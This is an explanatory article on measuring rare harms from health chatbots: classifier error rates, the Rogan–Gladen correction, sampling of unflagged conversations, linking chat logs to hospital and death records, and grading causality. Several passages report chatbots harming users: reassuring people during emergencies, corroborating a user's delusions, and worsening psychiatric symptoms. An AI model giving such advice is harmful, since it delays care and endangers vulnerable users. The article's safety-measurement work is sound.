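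If one conversation in 100 contained a missed emergency, about 90 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Developers should therefore be careful with results from test sets that contain many emergencies. Of the 600 conversations from Ash, about 1 percent involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 6 of the AI judge's 11 flags were correct. If a harm occurred in only one conversation in 10,000, about 1 in 85 flags from a judge with the same error rates would be correct.

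Some AI judges raise far more false alarms. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), an AI judge looked for medical answers that were more confident than the evidence allowed. Measured against the ratings of three doctors who didn't know its verdicts, the judge had 100 percent sensitivity and 55 percent specificity. A missed-emergency detector with that specificity would raise about 450,000 false alarms per million conversations.

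False flags also make it harder to compare two models. In 2.4 million conversations, the 99.9 percent classifier would raise about 2,400 false flags, and that number would vary by around 50 from chance alone. If missed emergencies doubled from one to two per 100,000 conversations, they would add only about 21 true flags. To detect that increase by counting flags, a developer would need nearly 200 million conversations per version, more than 80 times as many as with perfect labels.

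### Correcting the count

If a developer knows how often its classifier is wrong, it can estimate the true number of cases from the number of flags. The share of conversations flagged is the sum of the true and false flags:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to adjust the results of imperfect medical tests:

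**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

With 1,090 flags per million, the estimated rate is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0001. This matches the true rate of 100 missed emergencies per million.

It is right only because we knew the specificity exactly. Here is what happens to the estimate if the developer is very slightly unsure of it:

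| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated missed emergencies per million |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

The number of missed emergencies can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags. To estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, clinicians would have to label about 384,000 ordinary conversations. While finding that many, they would also come across about 38 missed emergencies, and the developer could use those to estimate their rate directly, without any correction.

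Studies rarely have close to that many labels. The specificity estimate for Ash's judge came from 594 conversations and had a 95 percent interval of 98.1 to 99.7 percent, a range equivalent to 3,000 to 19,000 false flags per million. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, one specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it were below zero.

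Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In a safety report, readers would take "zero missed emergencies" as good news. A developer should instead publish a range that includes the uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) points out that the ordinary Rogan–Gladen method treats those rates as known.

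The correction also can't make up for a classifier that misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge, used to check customer service agents, that caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct.

Comparisons between two models can also mislead if the classifier's accuracy differs between them. If the new model writes longer answers and this lowers the classifier's specificity by 0.01 percentage points, the old correction would show about 110 additional missed emergencies per million even if the true rate had not changed. The developer might then withdraw a good model. To prevent this, clinicians would have to label a new sample of conversations for each version.

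### Reading the flagged conversations

The obvious remedy for false alarms is two-stage review, in which clinicians read the conversations that the classifier flags. In the example, they would read 1,090 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take about 91 hours, which even a small company could afford. The developer would then have 90 real failures to study and fix, whether or not it could calculate a reliable rate.

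The method works only if the first stage is good. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could find medical answers that left out important information. The judges did little better than chance, and clinicians would still have had to read most of the dataset to catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers. Stamatis and colleagues at first sent clinicians any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in four runs and the chatbot's own safety classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the researchers required three flags out of four in the next batch.

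A second AI model would be cheaper than clinicians. If it had 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and its errors were independent of the classifier's, it would keep 81 of the 90 true flags and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be true. But if both models made errors on the same confusing conversations and half of the false flags survived, only 14 percent would be true.

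Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The task wasn't medical, but medical judgements probably have the same problem.

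Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more errors, which would favour mixing companies. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both report or cite evidence that more capable models share more errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

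### Searching the unflagged conversations

The ten missed emergencies that the classifier never flagged may be the most important, because they show what the developer's safety system fails to detect.

The missed harms occur in about one in 100,000 of the 998,910 unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 of these conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harm, or about 259,000 if they never read the same conversation twice. At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

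Stratified sampling reduces the number of reviews needed by dividing the conversations into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations mention a dangerous symptom, and eight of the ten missed cases are among them. The rate in that group is one in 2,500, so about 7,500 reviews would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling to estimate how much harmful content social media companies fail to catch, because simple random sampling could be too burdensome.

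If clinicians read 1,000 of the other 980,000 conversations and find no missed emergencies, the upper limit from the rule of three is still about 2,900 in that group. If they find one, the estimate for the group jumps from zero to 980, because each conversation they read represents 980. Stratified sampling is a good way to find examples, but it can't put a tight limit on the total unless the developer has some other reason to believe the low-risk group is safe.

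Importance sampling sets each item's chance of selection on a sliding scale instead of by group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses it to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. A model gives each post a risk score, and posts with high scores or many views are more likely to enter the sample. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. This keeps the sampling from exaggerating the total.

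In three policy areas, using risk scores to select samples raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower than ignoring them, while very aggressive use made it 2.9 times wider than moderate use. This is because, under very aggressive use, a violation with a low score rarely enters the sample but has a very large weight in the estimate when it does.

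Developers can also look for rare failures before release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers at once and repeatedly shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem to be heading for a failure. This could show that a chatbot tells one in 50,000 people who describe their chest pain in a particular way to rest at home, but it can't show how many people will describe it that way.

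### When clinicians disagree

The examples so far assume that clinicians label every conversation correctly. In practice, missed emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If clinicians mislabeled only one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a missed emergency, reading 300,000 unflagged conversations would produce about 300 false cases alongside three real ones. A second clinician could check these cases quickly, which would remove careless errors but not cases where reasonable doctors disagree.

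In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors had judged whether a chatbot's answer met a particular standard. The doctors disagreed in 22.5 percent of all cases and in 25.8 percent of those about emergency referrals. They mostly agreed about very good answers but often disagreed about borderline ones.

If two clinicians review 100 possible missed emergencies and disagree on 26, the number counted as missed emergencies changes by 26 depending on whether the developer requires one clinician or both to confirm each case. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the results and use the same rule for every model.

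Hiring different doctors probably wouldn't help much, since differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Showing reviewers more of the conversation might help, though it would reduce the user's privacy. It would not solve the problem, because missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

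### Groups too small to analyse

A chatbot may be safe on average but dangerous for people who write in a less common language or have an unusual condition. The rule of three applies to each group separately. About eight of the 98 AMIE patients in the final analysis were Hispanic or Latino. With zero safety stops among eight people, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the rate of stops is 31 percent, which is too high to rule out even frequent stops in that group.

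Even very large companies run short of data on small groups. If a group accounts for 1 percent of health conversations, a developer needs 240 million conversations per model version to get 2.4 million from that group. Pinterest takes one large sample and divides it by country, age of content and so on, which works well for big groups but gives wide intervals for small ones. Combining several weeks of data helps, as long as the model didn't change during those weeks. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. Among 20 groups with no real difference, we would expect one to look significant at the 5 percent level.

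A classifier can also create false differences between groups. Suppose its specificity is 99.9 percent in English but 99.8 percent in Portuguese, and the chatbot misses 100 emergencies per million conversations in both languages. The classifier would flag 1,090 English conversations per million and 2,090 Portuguese ones, making the chatbot appear almost twice as dangerous in Portuguese. To discover the error, the developer would need Portuguese-speaking clinicians to label a separate sample, and developers are least likely to do this for small groups.

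### What more data cannot fix

A larger log reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from wrong labels. With a billion conversations, the developer in the running example could report 1,090 flagged conversations per million, with a margin of error of about 2 per million. As an estimate of missed emergencies, that figure would still be nearly 11 times too high.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest write that unclear rules and labelling errors often affect their daily figures more than sampling error does, and that labelling more posts doesn't help when label quality is the limiting factor. Instead, they have to rewrite the instructions for the labelling model and ask people to check its work.

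Afrasyab tested whether a special prompt made four chatbots less overconfident when medical information was missing, and the size of the measured effect depended heavily on which AI judge labelled the answers. With one judge, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 21.8 to 27.7. With a second judge labelling the same answers, the fall was 13.1 points, far outside that interval, which covered only the uncertainty from the choice of cases and not from the choice of judge.

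Clinicians are a better standard than either judge, but they too work from a transcript. Collecting another million conversations like the disputed asthma case in the Mount Sinai test would not settle whether that case was an emergency. For a real user, the best evidence would be what happened to them after the conversation.

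## How can anyone find out what happened to the user afterwards?

A developer can see what its chatbot told someone with chest pain, and doctors can see whether that person had a heart attack. To connect the two, the developer can look for hints in later messages, ask the user, or read medical records that the user has chosen to share. Doctors can also ask patients about their chatbot use. Outcome linkage goes further by joining records of chatbot use to records of users' later health. Little of this has been done so far. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) reports that we still know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

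### Clues in the chat logs

Some users reveal what happened unprompted, as Scott Winters did when he brought up his rehabilitation. Another user might paste in a discharge letter and ask what it means. A developer that found such a message could search the account's previous few weeks for advice about the same symptoms.

Researchers have tried something similar with search engines. In *From Health Search to Healthcare* (2014), Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied the logs of 9,740 people who had agreed to share their searches through a browser toolbar. They compared what people searched for before and after looking up doctors and hospitals. The changes suggested that a search company might infer a visit to a doctor or hospital without tracking anyone's location, although White and Horvitz couldn't confirm that any visits had taken place.

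A year earlier, they and several colleagues had looked for a drug side effect in searches that about 6 million people made in 2010. Paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, can raise blood sugar when people take them together. About 10 percent of people who searched for both drugs also searched for words linked to high blood sugar, compared with about 5 percent and 4 percent of those who searched for only one. Scientists didn't report the interaction until 2011, so news coverage can't explain the difference.

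A chatbot developer could similarly compare users the chatbot reassured with users it told to go to hospital, by counting how many in each group later mention a hospital stay. But the count would miss users who stopped using the chatbot, including those who died.

When a user suddenly stops using a chatbot, that alone is weak evidence of harm. Suppose a chatbot reassures 10,000 daily users about chest pain, and 3 percent of daily users normally stop for two weeks because of holidays or a rival app. The developer would expect about 300 inactive accounts, give or take about 17 by chance. Ten more users who stopped because they were in intensive care would not stand out.

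England's telephone line for urgent health problems, NHS 111, has a similar difficulty. Callers hang up before speaking to an adviser in nearly 18 percent of its 20.6 million calls a year, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026). The researchers used records from outside the phone system to find out whether these people got care late.

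Repeated contact from the same user may be a more useful clue. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) studied NHS 111 callers who later died or needed organ support. Those who called three or more times had about four times the odds of having received non-urgent advice on their first call, compared with those who called once. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 9.7. A developer could look for the same pattern without outside data by finding users who repeatedly ask about one symptom.

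### Asking the user

In December 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched v-safe, which texted people who had signed up after a COVID-19 vaccination. Each text linked to a short survey about symptoms and whether the person had missed work or needed medical care. The surveys came daily for a week, weekly until the sixth week, and then at longer intervals for a year. When someone reported needing care, staff could phone them for a fuller report. About 10 million people took part.

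The morning after a user describes a potentially urgent symptom, a chatbot could send a message asking whether they got care, when, and what the doctor found. The developer should include people the chatbot sent to hospital, so that it can compare them with those the chatbot reassured. The message would remind some people that they were getting worse, and they would go to hospital. That would be good for them, but the survey would then understate how much harm the chatbot does without a reminder.

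People seem willing to say what they did after a chat, which developers can't see. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3 percent of participants said they had postponed seeing a doctor because an AI tool reassured them, and 25.3 percent said they had sought care because one recommended it. The survey doesn't show how many of the postponed visits mattered.

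Google has tried a follow-up message on a large scale. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested an experimental symptom chatbot in the Fitbit app. Participants could report a doctor's diagnosis at the end of the chat, and those who had not yet seen a doctor got a notification two weeks later. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those (9 percent) reported a diagnosis, though many of the others may have had none to report.

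Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis differed little from the rest in age, gender and weight, and a statistical model did only slightly better than guessing at predicting who would report one. This is reassuring about demographic bias, but it can't show whether people who became seriously ill were less likely to answer, because the researchers don't know what happened to the people who didn't report a diagnosis.

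### When harmed users don't answer

Suppose a chatbot tells 10,000 users to wait, and 100 of them come to harm. If the developer surveyed all 10,000, it would get few answers from those in hospital and none from those who had died.

| | Users | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Not harmed | 9,900 | 60% | 5,940 |
| Total | 10,000 | 59.5% | 5,950 |

In the survey, 10 of 5,950 respondents (0.17 percent) report harm, although the true rate is 1 percent. This gap is non-response bias, and a larger survey wouldn't reduce it. The survey can also overestimate harm if angry users are especially likely to answer.

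Without assumptions about the 4,050 people who didn't answer, the survey only narrows the harm rate to between 0.1 percent, if none of them came to harm, and 40.6 percent, if all of them did.

The usual remedy is weighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the respondents resemble the whole group. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 users over 65 come to harm, along with 20 of the 8,000 younger users. If 30 percent of the older users and 70 percent of the younger ones answer, and harmed users in each age group are as likely to answer as unharmed ones, the survey finds 38 harms among 6,200 respondents, or 0.6 percent. Counting each older respondent as 3.33 people and each younger one as 1.43 brings the estimate back to the true rate of 1 percent.

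Weighting by age works here because age explains all of the difference in who answers. In the original example, harmed users of every age answer less often than unharmed ones, so weighting by age leaves the estimate at 0.17 percent. The developer can't give the ten harmed people who answered enough weight to represent the 90 who didn't, because it doesn't know those 90 exist.

Tracing a random sample of the non-responders can correct this. Investigators might pick 400 of the 4,050 and find out what happened to each by phoning them, contacting a relative they had named, or checking medical and death records with permission. They would expect to find about nine harms, which scales up to about 91 among all 4,050. Adding the ten from the survey gives a rate of 1 percent. This estimate is unbiased, though its margin of error is wide, from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

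Investigators have to trace even the people who are hard to reach. If they found all the unharmed people in their sample but only half of the harmed ones, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 percent. Phone calls alone would probably produce that kind of error, so they would need records.

### Records that users connect themselves

Some chatbot developers already hold users' medical records. Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have been able to connect Apple Health and medical records from supported hospital systems. If someone asks about chest pain on Monday and a hospital records a heart attack on Thursday, the same account could contain both the question and the diagnosis.

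OpenAI presents ChatGPT's connected-records feature as a way to compare lab results or prepare for appointments. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it uses the records to personalise a response. A user who gives that permission may not have agreed to let a safety team check whether earlier advice harmed them, so OpenAI should ask for that separately. It would also need to copy the health outcome from the records promptly, because it deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source.

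People who connect their health records probably differ from other users. They have a regular doctor or hospital, and they may be chronically ill or unusually organised. Uninsured people who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor would be missing from the data.

Data from a watch might partly show what happened to a user afterwards. Among people whom SymptomAI diagnosed with a respiratory infection, Breda and colleagues found that measurements such as night-time heart rate had shifted in the days before the conversation. If readings kept getting worse after a chatbot had reassured someone, the developer could send its follow-up question sooner. The developer couldn't tell from the readings whether the person had pneumonia or a bad cold.

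### Searching patients' notes

Health services can look for harm by searching patient records for mentions of chatbots. Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, where staff wrote more than ten million notes between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT" (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*), and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Eleven of these cases involved worsening delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

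Descriptions of the study differ on how many people it covered. Reiter refers to notes from 1.5 million people, which is close to the region's whole population (1.4 million, according to Petrova), but the researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients. A count of 38 is about one in 1,400 of the patients screened and about one in 37,000 of the region's population.

We can't calculate the risk to psychiatric patients who use chatbots from either figure, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used one. If one in ten did, the rate among users would be about one in 140. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30 percent. That is surely too high, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to have caused trouble.

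The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period. In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release for the study, research group leader Søren Dinesen Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". According to the release, the study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm.

The same search would probably find few missed physical emergencies. Staff can only record what they hear, and in the Saudi survey 66 percent of those who answered a question about it had not told their doctor that they used AI. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 63 percent of young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. Sometimes a doctor learns of chatbot use only by accident. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with psychosis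 whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages after confiscating her phone.

### Asking patients in hospital

A sentinel hospital would ask every suitable emergency patient the same questions about chatbots, rather than rely on patients to mention them. Grasso, Rogalski and colleagues (2025) show how this might work with internet searches in *When Patients Go to "Dr. Google"*. Medical students approached 576 emergency patients at a Baltimore hospital over a year. Of the 214 who agreed to take part, 62 had looked online before coming. The researchers then checked hospital records for how many lab tests and scans each participant had, and whether the hospital admitted them.

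The study's 214 participants made up 0.4 percent of the department's 52,852 visits that year, and the students approached whoever was convenient. Patients who had searched were more likely to leave before their care was complete (27 percent against 16 percent), but with so few people, chance could explain the difference. A sentinel network looking for missed emergencies would need enough hospitals to ask far more people, and would need to ask relatives when the patient is too ill to talk.

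Asking patients about their chatbot use need not take long. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking which models patients use, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on their lives. Emergency staff would also need to know when the patient asked the chatbot about the current problem, what it advised, and what the patient had planned to do before asking. If the patient opened the conversation on their phone, staff could check most of the answers immediately.

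Emergency departments already ask patients about related subjects. A 2026 German survey, *Comparing emergency medical service and walk-in patients in German emergency departments*, covered whether patients would be willing to use a digital self-assessment tool. Asking whether they had consulted a chatbot on the day of their visit would add one item to the 18-item questionnaire.

Poison centres could also help, because they already collect outcomes. They take calls from the public and from hospitals, and their staff often call back to learn how a patient is doing. If staff also asked where the caller got the idea or the dose, they might find cases like that of the man who replaced his table salt with bromide. Poison centres would not hear about a blood clot that a chatbot mistook for a pulled muscle, because it isn't a poisoning.

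When someone dies at home, a coroner or medical examiner may have the best chance of finding the conversation. These officials investigate sudden and unexplained deaths and can sometimes examine the person's phone. But once an autopsy has found a cause of death, such as a blocked artery, they have little reason to look for a chatbot conversation. Selected offices, known as sentinel sites, could check for recent health conversations in a fixed sample of sudden deaths, with the family's agreement, instead of only in suspicious ones.

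None of these sources alone can give a rate, because they don't include users who took the same advice and recovered. They also leave out people who never seek care. HealthDay (2026) reported that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27 percent said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 percent said they couldn't.

### What telephone triage has already done

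Researchers studying telephone triage have solved much of this problem by linking calls to hospital and death records. Marincowitz and colleagues traced 40,261 adults who called NHS 111 in Yorkshire with suspected COVID-19 between March and June 2020. The service advised 24,335 of them to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. Within 30 days, 310 of them (1.3 percent) had died or needed organ support.

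The same 310 people were 26 percent of the 1,200 callers who had such an outcome. This percentage measures how often the service failed to recognise people who would become gravely ill, while the earlier percentage measures the risk to a caller who gets non-urgent advice. Both are correct, so a chatbot company could choose whichever looked better.

Of the 1,200 callers, about 360 had no hospital admission on record. Organ support takes place in hospital, so nearly all of them must have died without being admitted. A study that used hospital admissions without death records would have missed 30 percent of the worst outcomes.

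Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 calls in north-west England to hospital records for the next 24 hours. In all of these calls, a clinician, usually a nurse, had reassessed the patient after the first call handler. The researchers counted possible under-triage in two ways:

- Emergency staff rated 3,003 patients as needing immediate or very urgent care, and the telephone clinician had rated 493 of them (16.4 percent) as less urgent than "within 6 hours".
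- Hospitals admitted 7,931 patients, and the telephone clinician had given 1,477 of them (18.6 percent) a similarly low rating.

Only 1.7 percent of all calls met either definition, and not all of these were mistakes. Of the 1,477 patients in the second group, 937 went home within a day of admission, and 66 of those admissions were planned. For the same reason, a chatbot study would need doctors to review a sample of its cases.

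The results also depend on how long researchers follow people. Of the 1,200 serious outcomes that Marincowitz and colleagues counted, 320 occurred within three days and 670 within a week. A short window misses many harms, but a long one includes people whose decline nobody could have foreseen during the call. A study of children's calls, *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, counted emergency visits within 48 hours and admissions within seven days. Those windows seem a sensible starting point for chatbots. Researchers also have to exclude unrelated visits, such as one for a broken ankle three days after a question about a headache. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* did this by grouping a patient's contacts about the same complaint.

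Linkage can show what people did as well as what happened to them. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls to emergency department visits and found that 11 percent of callers went to an emergency department after advice to look after themselves or see a GP. According to Sexton and colleagues' summary of that study, hospitals admitted 37 percent of the patients who went despite advice to look after themselves. The admitted patients' own judgement may have protected them from bad advice, and a developer could not learn this from its chatbot's logs alone.

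The nearest equivalent for an app is a Portuguese study of Ada, a symptom checker inside the app of the private hospital network CUF. Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, searched CUF's records for visits in the 14 days after each assessment, then emailed participants who had none. They traced 529 people through the records and 192 through email alone, but did not learn what happened to the other 749 of their 1,470 participants. The network had invited 33,746 users, so they learned what happened to about 2 percent of those invited.

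The people whose behaviour the researchers could trace had received more emergency-level advice than the missing people, and were more likely to have planned emergency care. The researchers also told people not to use the checker in an emergency. CUF charges a large deposit for admission, so many patients go to public hospitals instead. CUF's records don't show those stays, so a participant who died in a public hospital could have been among the 749.

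Cotte and colleagues report that only 5 of 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned later needed the emergency department. They describe the 207 as users who had first intended to seek emergency care, but only 96 participants with known behaviour had that intention, and 37 of those chose something else. The 207 must include people who swapped a specialist for a GP. The result is much less reassuring about people who decide against going to hospital because of an app's advice.

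### Choosing a fair comparison

Linked records can show how many people were harmed after getting a chatbot's advice, but researchers need a comparison to learn how many were harmed because of it.

A cohort study follows people after they receive advice. Its main problem is that chatbots, like nurses, give different advice depending on how ill people are. In Marincowitz and colleagues' data, 5.6 percent of callers who got urgent help died or needed organ support, compared with 1.3 percent of those who got non-urgent advice. The two groups were not equally ill to begin with, so these figures don't show that telling people to wait saves lives. Researchers can adjust for age and symptoms, but chat logs often lack the most important details.

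A case-control study starts from the outcome, so researchers can study rare harms without following a million healthy users. They might compare 200 patients whose appendix burst before they reached hospital with 200 whose appendix had not, and ask how many in each group had received reassurance from a chatbot. But patients may misremember. Suppose 30 in each group were reassured, and all 30 remember it in the burst group but only 20 do in the other. The odds ratio would then be 1.6 instead of 1. Checking the chats would remove that error, as long as both groups are equally willing to share them.

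A self-controlled study compares each person with themselves at different times. For example, researchers might check whether someone is more likely to enter hospital in the week after a chatbot conversation than in other weeks. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same for that person, such as diabetes or poverty. But people ask about chest pain because they have it, so hospital visits will cluster after the conversation even if the advice is perfect. The design works well for vaccines because people usually get them when they feel healthy, but it works badly for chatbots.

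| Design | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Users who got different advice | Sicker people get more urgent advice, and harmed users drop out |
| Case-control | Patients with and without the harm | Harmed patients remember the advice better |
| Self-controlled | The same person at different times | New symptoms prompt both the question and the hospital visit |

Developers have a better option that hospitals lack, which is to assign users to different versions of a chatbot at random. Breda and colleagues did this with five versions of SymptomAI. If a developer released a new model to a random half of its users, the two halves would be about equally ill at the start. The developer could then link both groups to hospital and death records, and any difference in late heart attacks beyond chance would be due to the model. Detecting a rare harm this way would require an enormous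 number of users. The comparison would show whether one version is more dangerous than another, but not whether people would be safer with no chatbot. Case-control studies in sentinel hospitals are probably the most practical way to begin answering that question.

### Who should hold the linked data

The English studies relied on a public body that could identify patients in every dataset. The ambulance service in Yorkshire sent callers' details to NHS Digital, which managed England's national health data at the time. NHS Digital found the matching hospital and death records, and the researchers received data with codes in place of names. The data excluded patients who had registered an objection to such uses, and the researchers rounded totals to the nearest five so that nobody could identify an individual.

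Every patient in the English system has an NHS number, and fewer than 2 percent of the call records lacked one. A chatbot account may have only an email address and a made-up birthday. If the body doing the matching could identify only 70 percent of users and counted everyone else as healthy, it would record 70 harms for every 100 that occurred. It should report the outcomes of unmatched users as unknown.

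The law makes the transfer harder. In the EU and the UK, using health data requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis, such as certain kinds of research or public health work. In the US, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not a chatbot that someone uses independently, so the chat logs and medical records to be linked start out under different rules.

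Asking each user for consent is the most respectful approach, but it produces a smaller, more biased dataset. In the Portuguese study, only 1,533 of the 4,812 people who answered the questions after their assessment shared their report with CUF. Many people would also have reservations about sharing with a chatbot. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that Americans who use chatbots for health are split on whether they are comfortable sharing personal health information. An opt-out system like England's would include far more people, but it would need a legal basis and much better publicity than a line in the terms of service.

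The developer is a poor choice to hold the linked data, because it would gain its users' medical histories and would be investigating itself. If hospitals held the data, they would see conversations that patients never meant to show a doctor. A public health agency or a university with a secure data centre has less of a conflict of interest, and it could do most of the work without transcripts. The developer would send an identifier, the date, the type of symptom, the urgency of the advice and the model version. The agency or university would add the outcome, remove the identifier and let approved analysts study the linked data.

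For a suspicious case, such as someone who died the day after the chatbot told them to rest, investigators would still need to read the conversation. They could ask the family for permission. The developer would have to keep the transcript until that request arrived, which could take months if investigators had to wait for the death to be registered.

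## When does a warning sign justify changing or withdrawing a model?

Investigators who have the conversation and the hospital record still have to decide whether the advice contributed to the harm. Drug safety staff face the same problem whenever someone falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the WHO-UMC scale, which the World Health Organization developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish foundation that analyses reports of side effects from around the world.

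### Judging a single case

The scale has six grades, from "certain" to "unassessable" (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024, *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*). Assessors ask whether the timing fits, whether a disease or another drug could explain the event, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the problem returned when they took it again.

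Investigators assessing whether a chatbot harmed a patient need to consider timing and other possible causes, as they would for a drug. They can sometimes stop and restart a drug to see whether a reaction returns, but they can't do that with a ten-hour delay in getting care. Instead, they can send the same messages to the same model version 100 times and count how often it repeats the mistake. This doesn't show whether the mistake hurt a particular patient.

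For a missed emergency, the grade would depend on four questions:

1. Was the advice wrong, given what the user had typed?
2. Did the user follow it?
3. Did the delay make the outcome worse?
4. What would the user have done without the chatbot?

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot at 9 pm that she has had pressure in her jaw and upper back for an hour and feels sweaty and sick. Her husband wants to call an ambulance, and she asks whether that would be an overreaction. The chatbot suggests indigestion or a strained muscle and tells her to see a doctor if she still feels unwell in a few days. She replies that she'll go to bed. At 7 the next morning her husband calls an ambulance, and doctors find that a heart attack has permanently weakened her heart.

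Anyone who knows that a conversation was followed by a heart attack will find the warning signs in it obvious. The doctors who judge the chatbot's advice should therefore see only the messages, mixed with similar conversations that ended harmlessly. Three doctors might review the messages this way and all choose emergency care.

Her last message suggests that she followed the advice, but it is usually less clear whether a user did. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found from interviews that people use self-triage tools to gather and analyse information but make the final decision themselves. Someone who stays at home may do so because of the chatbot's advice, a sister's opinion or their own wish not to make a fuss.

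The third question needs a specialist. A cardiologist would probably conclude that treatment ten hours earlier would have saved some of the heart muscle.

The fourth question is the hardest, but in this case the woman mentioned in the transcript that her husband wanted to call an ambulance. Without the chatbot, he probably would have called one that night. She might still have talked him out of it, so the case rates "probable" and not "certain". If she had written that she was going to bed whatever the chatbot answered, it would rate only "possible".

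| Grade | What it could mean for a missed emergency |
|---|---|
| Certain | Records answer all four questions and leave no other plausible explanation |
| Probable | The advice was wrong, the user followed it, and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The advice was wrong and the timing fits, but the illness or the user's own reluctance could also explain the outcome |
| Unlikely | The user ignored the advice, or the damage had already happened |
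| Conditional | Investigators are waiting for more evidence, such as the transcript |
| Unassessable | The evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it |

Few cases would reach "certain", because the fourth question is about something that didn't happen. On the public evidence, Scott Winters's case would probably rate no higher than "possible", since he may already have had small clots when he first asked for advice. Assessors will also disagree. Manjhi and colleagues note that this happens with drugs too, especially when information is incomplete, and that no method of judging causality is universally accepted.

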